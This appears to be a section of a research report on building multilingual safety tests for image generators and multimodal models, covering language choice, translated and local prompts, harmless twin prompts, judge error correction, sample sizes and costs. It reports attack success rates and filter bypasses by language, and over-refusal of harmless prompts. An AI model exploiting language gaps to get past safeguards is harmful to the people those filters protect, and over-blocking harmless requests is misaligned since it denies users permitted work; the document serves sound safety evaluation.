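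The documentation is also inconsistent about languages. French and German appear in the main list of languages but not among the values for the API's language setting. Google Cloud states in one place that Imagen detects the language if the user doesn't specify one, but elsewhere gives English as the default. Testers should therefore set the language explicitly and record the setting. Google Cloud also doesn't explain in this documentation whether its filters check the prompt before or after translation, which is a more serious omission for safety testing.

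Language support can also vary between versions. In 2025 documentation for a preview of Imagen 4, Google Cloud listed English as fully supported and marked Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish as preview features. The list did not include French or German.

According to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, OpenAI claims "significant gains" in the model's handling of Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. This claim about ability does not cover whether the safeguards kept up in those languages.

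The system card for the next version, Images 2.5, gives no results by language and doesn't state the language of the test prompts. Both new models would have shown users unsafe pictures for slightly fewer prompts than Images 2.0 (1.64%), but the differences were not statistically significant. If the prompts were all in English, these results are little evidence of how safe the models are for Bengali speakers. If the prompts were in many languages, the average could hide a high rate in one of them.

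OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, which followed in November 2026.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of a new moderation model, mentioned earlier, compared the model's performance across languages. The results measure how well this classifier recognises harmful material, not how often an image model produces a harmful picture from, for example, a Hindi prompt.

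## What a multilingual safety test needs

To find out how often an image model produces harmful images from Hindi prompts, testers have to write the prompts, run them and look at the results. The experiments described so far include most parts of a good test, but none has all of them.

Two larger benchmarks help with the design. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) pairs 400 short English prompts with photographs, and native speakers translated the prompts into ten other languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. Both test models that read a picture and answer in text, so their rates don't apply to image generators, but testing an image generator involves many of the same design choices.

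### Choosing the languages

A test in Hindi and Arabic would show whether a model does worse in those languages than in English, but not why. Both languages use a non-Latin script, both are distant from English, and both have a small share of the text in most training sets. Any of these could produce the same result. Adding a few more languages and looking for a correlation helps less than one might hope, as Kakebayashi and Mori's nine data points showed. Pairs that differ mainly in one respect are more informative:

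| Pair | Main difference | Roughly the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German and Icelandic | amount of training text | Germanic family, Latin script |
| Norwegian and Finnish | distance from English | amount of text on the web, Latin script |
| Serbian in Latin letters and in Cyrillic | script | the language itself |

The pairs are imperfect because a model may have learned from more Serbian in one script than in the other, and a closed model's training text may not resemble the public web. The number of users also affects how much a result matters, though it doesn't cause the result. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, so it is useful mainly for diagnosis, while Hindi belongs in the test because hundreds of millions of people could write prompts in it.

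In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded most often in Finnish (44.0%) and least often in English (37.5%) and Norwegian, averaged over 11 models. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models may have followed Norwegian instructions poorly, but that seems doubtful. The models probably had about as much Finnish as Norwegian to learn from, and Finnish shares far less with English, so poor comprehension should have lowered the Finnish rate at least as much. Perhaps safety training in English carries over more easily to a related language like Norwegian.

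Comparing pairs of languages is more useful than grouping them under broad labels such as "high-resource". This benchmark counts only English and Chinese as high-resource, so it really compares those two with the other eight languages. The lower group includes French, German and Spanish, although each has more captioned pictures than Chinese in LAION-5B.

The gap between languages can change from one version of a model to the next, so a tester would have to repeat the test for each new version. Across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 31.3%. But for requests whose harmful part was in the text, the difference between the two groups of languages grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The models improved most in Chinese and English, which may be related to Alibaba being a Chinese company.

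### Translated prompts and local ones

Translated prompts keep the request constant across languages, and they work best when the translators know what each prompt is for. Röttger and colleagues gave their translators the photographs as well as the English text, which let them choose the right grammatical gender for words like "this".

Shi and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 10,044 pairs per language. They generated much of the material with AI models and had people check it. The reviewers rejected 45,000 of 145,440 candidates and corrected 18.5% of those they kept. The errors included bad pictures and unreadable lettering as well as bad translations, but the figures are still a good reason to review such material before using it.

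Even a perfect translation reflects the original writer's concerns. The students who contributed to PLACES objected to pictures that no English test set would have included prompts for. So a test also needs prompts based on local life, which local writers can produce by adapting existing prompts or writing new ones.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tried cultural adaptation on text-only language models. They machine-translated harmful English questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each question to fit local life while keeping its harmful intent.

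The researchers looked inside the models instead of grading their answers:

1. They averaged a model's internal numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. Earlier work links this difference, the "refusal direction", to a model's decision to refuse.
2. They calculated the same difference for each African language.
3. They measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained.

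The main results cover 12 combinations of three models and four languages. In 11 of them, the harmful prompts retained less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at about 27%. Adaptation changed these figures very little, lowering the signal in ten of the 12 combinations by at most about three percentage points. In other layers of the models, it sometimes raised the signal. The average probability of a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the adapted ones.

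Literal translations would therefore have been enough to find the main failure in these models, which had barely learned to refuse harmful requests in these languages. The models were small, and Oppong and colleagues note that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages. Local wording might matter more in a model that does refuse literally translated Hausa prompts.

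Prompts adapted from an English test set still make the same requests as the originals. New prompts from local writers can cover other subjects, but they then differ from the English set in both subject and language. Translating the local prompts into English helps separate the two effects. If a prompt written in Hausa gets past a filter in both languages, the filter probably doesn't recognise the subject as harmful, but if only the Hausa version gets past, the language is the likelier cause.

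### Harmless twins

Each harmful prompt needs a harmless counterpart that is equally long and complicated. If the model draws the harmless version correctly, it can probably understand the harmful one too. If the filter blocks the harmless version, it is blocking too much. Leng and colleagues wrote such counterparts in English but not in Chinese.

Suppose that, with all filters off, a model produces unsafe pictures from 30% of harmful prompts in English and 10% in another language. It correctly draws 90% of the matching harmless prompts in English and 30% in the other language. The unsafe rate is a third of the comprehension rate in both languages, so poor comprehension could explain the entire difference. Dividing by the comprehension rate is only a rough correction, because a model may know everyday words in a language but not its crude ones.

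A multilingual safety test needs to measure comprehension as well as refusals of harmless prompts. Shi and colleagues translated two existing sets of harmless prompts and found that models wrongly refused 1.9% of them in English and Chinese and 2.8% in the other languages. For Google's Gemma 3, the rates were 2.0% and 5.3%. These rates measure over-blocking but not comprehension, because a model that misunderstood a question and answered a different one would not count as refusing.

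Twins can also expose a failure in the opposite direction. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model that Röttger and colleagues tested, gave unsafe answers to 36.5% of the Hindi prompts and 3.0% of the English ones. All the prompts in this part of the test were "Should I…?" questions about something dangerous, and the model began its Hindi answers with "yes" much more often than its answers in other languages. Those answers may have been endorsements of the dangerous act, or the model may have produced "yes" without correctly interpreting the question. Harmless questions whose right answer is no would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

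A few hundred English prompts with typos or new wording, like the typo control in the dialect audit, would show how much results change when the text is merely unusual.

### Recording what happened to each prompt

A single unsafe rate combines outcomes that call for different repairs. A tester should record at least these, for the harmful prompts and their twins:

| Outcome | Meaning for a harmful prompt | Meaning for its harmless twin |
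| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked before drawing | the prompt filter worked | over-blocking |
| Blocked after drawing | the image checker worked | over-blocking |
| Picture shows what was asked | safety failure | success |
| Picture is relevant but milder | the model or rewriter softened the request | possible needless softening |
| Picture is broken or unrelated | comprehension failure | comprehension failure |
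| Picture is unsafe in a way nobody asked for | accidental harm | accidental harm |

A tester using a commercial API may not be able to tell the first two rows apart. To identify the others, the tester needs only the picture and someone who understands the prompt.

Röttger and colleagues used a similar scheme for text answers. An answer was "safe by design" if the model recognised the danger, for example by advising against the act. It was "safe by accident" if the model misread the prompt, asked what the user meant or produced nonsense. These are some of the results for MiniCPM-2.6:

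| Language | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Safe by design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3.0% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 12.5% | 85.0% |
| Chinese | 0.5% | 21.5% | 78.0% |
| French | 11.0% | 20.0% | 69.0% |
| Farsi | 4.0% | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Arabic | 3.0% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| Hindi | 36.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% |

The unsafe rate was the same in English and Arabic, but the model detected the danger in 92% of the English prompts and only 15% of the Arabic ones.

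The *MSTS* results also show how much one language can affect an average. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the model is generally less safe outside English, but the nine non-English languages other than Hindi average 4.7%, compared with 3.0% for English. With 200 prompts per language, chance could explain that difference. The model is clearly less safe in French than in English, but not in Spanish or Chinese.

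Finer categories make labelling harder. In the English part of the study, two annotators agreed on whether an answer was safe 97.4% of the time, but agreed on its exact category only 79.9% of the time. Experts had to settle 803 of the 4,000 cases. The extra work seems worthwhile, because the safe-or-unsafe label alone would not have shown the difference between English and Arabic.

### Checking the judge in every language

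A judge that misses more harm in one language than in another can create a gap that doesn't exist. Its errors follow a simple formula:

observed unsafe rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose 30% of results are truly unsafe in both English and Hindi, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If it catches 95% of the unsafe results in English but only 75% in Hindi, the observed rates will be 29.9% and 23.9%. Hindi looks six points safer for no reason except the judge. A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

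true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For Hindi, this gives (0.239 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02), or 0.30. The error rates have to come from a sample that speakers of each language have labelled.

Shi and colleagues checked their automated judge, GPT-5, against human judgments on 3,840 answers. The two agreed 95.8% of the time in English and 91.4% in Finnish. The attack success rates in those languages differ by only 6.5 points, so if most of the judge's Finnish errors were false alarms, they could account for the whole difference. Overall agreement doesn't show how many errors were false alarms and how many were missed attacks, so testers should report the two error rates separately.

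Agreement can also look high when unsafe results are rare. Fewer than 5% of the English answers that Röttger and colleagues collected were unsafe, so a judge that called everything safe would have been right about 95% of the time. The best of the eight automated judges they tried, Gemini 1.5, found 68% of the unsafe answers, and only 53% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. These were 2024 models, and current ones are probably better. Oppong and colleagues avoided automated judges for low-resource languages because the models' answers were often garbled and ideas of harm vary between cultures.

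An evaluator can judge whether a generated image is harmful from the image alone. But checking whether the model understood the request requires comparing the image with text, usually with CLIP.

Gheorghe and colleagues tested how well CLIP matches text and pictures by having it search a photo collection using captions in seven languages. The table shows the share of the top ten results that were relevant for the original CLIP and for a version with a multilingual text encoder.

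| Caption language | Original CLIP | Multilingual version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.177 | 0.206 |
| French | 0.063 | 0.171 |
| Romanian | 0.015 | 0.153 |
| Arabic | 0.001 | 0.130 |
| Hindi | 0.000 | 0.119 |

The original CLIP found almost nothing in Arabic or Hindi, so if a tester used it to compare a picture with a Hindi prompt, a perfect picture could score as badly as a broken one. The multilingual version is much better, but its Hindi result is still little more than half its English result.

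Gheorghe and colleagues used CLIP to score the generated images against the English captions, so the low Hindi scores in that part of their study reflect the images and not CLIP's poor Hindi. Prompts from local writers have no English original, so someone has to translate them for scoring, even if the image generator never receives the translation.

### Judges who know the culture

Some pictures are offensive only to people who recognise a local symbol or gesture. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge without that knowledge misses. They started from documented examples, such as entries in catalogues of hate symbols, and required at least two independent sources for each. A language model turned these into 10,709 prompts for ordinary-looking scenes in six world regions, and a native speaker from the region confirmed that each was harmful there. Another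 2,648 prompts, whose harm is obvious anywhere, served as controls.

All the judges were the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B. For each region, the researchers told it to act as a cultural anthropologist from that region and gave it a paragraph of background knowledge. A seventh, "culture-blind" judge did the same scoring task without these instructions. The judges read descriptions of the requested scenes, not pictures, and scored their harm from 0 to 10.

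| Prompts | Judge for the right region | Culture-blind judge | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | 0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The two judges agreed on the controls, so the regional judge wasn't simply harsher about everything. The researchers told every judge which kind of harm to look for, which probably helped the culture-blind judge and made the gap between the two smaller than it would be in practice.

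The results are less clear for other models. On the East Asian prompts, GPT-5.4 scored culture-specific harm 0.40 points higher when it played the regional expert, but it also scored the controls 0.20 points higher, so about half the effect could come from harsher scoring in general. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the increases were 0.82 and 0.18 points, which fits the original finding better.

One experiment tested whether the background knowledge given to a judge mattered, or only its assigned role. The East Asian judge averaged 7.67 with a paragraph about its own region, 7.45 with no paragraph and 7.16 with the paragraph about Europe. The content of the paragraph therefore mattered, though the one about the judge's own region added only 0.22 points compared with no paragraph. Playing a regional expert can also make a judge worse at recognising harms in other regions. Judges from the three eastern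 regions scored European and North American prompts 0.19 points lower than the culture-blind judge did.

A more serious limitation is the benchmark's lack of harmless prompts. A regional judge could give high scores to any scene containing a familiar local object, and this would count as cultural knowledge. Pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one would be especially useful here, because most pictures of a gesture or a piece of clothing are inoffensive. The benchmark also uses only English prompts and very broad regions. One region combines India and Bangladesh with Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and none covers sub-Saharan Africa, where students found many of the problems in PLACES.

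The evidence from real filters is mixed as well. On five image generators, 96.3% of a sample of culture-specific prompts got past both the prompt filter and the image checker, but so did about 88% of the controls, which were obviously harmful. Llama Guard 4, a separate prompt filter, blocked slightly more of the culture-specific prompts (54.4%) than of the controls (50.5%), although its rate for religious harm was only 37.1%.

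Jang and colleagues describe their simulated judges as a measuring instrument and not a source of truth, which seems right. Such judges could help select pictures for people from the region to review, but they shouldn't decide the final label.

### How many prompts

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 20% in one language and 30% in another. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. The number of independent prompts it needs in each language is

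n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / 0.1² ≈ 293

Here 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 0.1 is the difference between them. Other comparisons need very different numbers:

| Comparison | Prompts per language |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 30% | about 293 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |
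| 20% and 30%, for nine languages each compared with English | about 490 |
| 20% and 30%, with translated pairs that usually agree | about 155 |

The third row is relevant to commercial systems such as OpenAI's Images 2.5, whose test found unsafe results for about 1% of difficult prompts. Showing that this rate doubles in Hindi would take thousands of prompts. The fourth row uses a stricter threshold because making nine comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm. The last row assumes that a prompt and its translation get different results in only 20% of cases. Comparing the two lets each prompt act as its own control, which is another advantage of translation.

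A test can find no unsafe results even when the true rate is above zero. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to Röttger and colleagues' 200 prompts in any language, but the true rate in each language could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Extra pictures from the same prompt add much less information than extra prompts. If a prompt produces one unsafe picture, it will probably produce more. The equivalent number of independent pictures is roughly

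total pictures / [1 + (pictures per prompt − 1) × correlation]

Leng and colleagues made ten pictures from each of 30 prompts. If the correlation between pictures from the same prompt were 0.5, the 300 pictures would give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If all ten pictures from each prompt gave the same result, the 300 would give only as much information as 30.

Prompts that share a source cause the same problem. Jang and colleagues' 10,709 prompts come from only 1,452 documented examples. When they treated every prompt as independent, the regional judge scored significantly higher in 42 of 60 combinations of region and type of harm. When they grouped prompts with the same underlying explanation of harm, the difference remained significant in only 23, the figure they rightly rely on.

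The 100,440 pairs in Lingua-SafetyBench also include many versions of the same content. Each pair exists in ten languages, and in about half the benchmark, each harmful idea appears in three kinds of picture. The published margins of error are about what they would be if every answer were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

### What the test costs

A test with 300 harmful prompts and 300 twins, each written in English and eight other languages, would produce 5,400 pictures at one per prompt. Even at a hypothetical ten cents each, the pictures would cost only $540.

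Translation is also practical, at least for simple prompts. Gheorghe and colleagues' translators spent an estimated 640 hours on 49,505 captions, or about 47 seconds each, mostly correcting machine translations. At that speed, 600 prompts would take about one working day. Harmful prompts full of slang would take much longer, but even if they took ten times as long, each language would need only about two weeks' work.

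Skilled reviewers are harder to find than translations. Röttger and colleagues had translations of all 400 prompts, but their annotation budget limited the multilingual test to half the prompts, two models and one native speaker per language.

The work can also harm the people who do it. For CuRSE-Bench, 26 unpaid volunteers checked the prompts. They knew beforehand that the material was offensive, and they were free to leave at any time. But only two of them covered South America's 1,893 culture-specific prompts, so they must have read at least 900 each on average. Pictures are probably worse to look at than descriptions are to read, so the budget should include counselling, as it did at one PLACES site.

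Making one picture per prompt instead of ten also limits how many disturbing pictures reviewers see, and the other nine would add little information. Automated sorting can reduce this exposure further, as long as people also check a random sample of the pictures it marks as safe.

Publishing the harmful prompts lets other researchers repeat the test, but it may help people who want to misuse an image model. Developers could also train on published prompts, which would make a good score less meaningful. The danger of publishing depends on the prompts. Those in MSTS are simple, explicit questions that anyone could think of, and Röttger and colleagues released them openly. Jang and colleagues use prompts that are meant to look innocent, so the researchers offer the full set only to vetted researchers who sign an agreement, and they don't distribute pictures. A team could publish its harmless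 twins, its instructions to reviewers and its results by language, and keep the harmful prompts under similar controls. Others could then check the comprehension results without seeing the harmful prompts.

### Many languages or a few

Running the full test in 100 languages would take 60,000 prompts and reviewers for every language. Testing eight or ten well-chosen languages would cost far less, and including pairs like Norwegian and Finnish would make it easier to see why results differ.

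A sensible compromise is to run the harmless prompts in as many languages as possible, since they cost little to run and don't upset anyone. The full safety test could cover the diagnostic pairs and every widely used language that the model follows reasonably well. Languages it follows poorly would be retested after each upgrade.

Testing a model in a few languages can't show how safe it is in the others. Hindi and Farsi are related, both use non-Latin scripts, and MiniCPM-2.6 misunderstood a large share of the prompts in each, yet its unsafe rate was around 4% in Farsi and 36.5% in Hindi.
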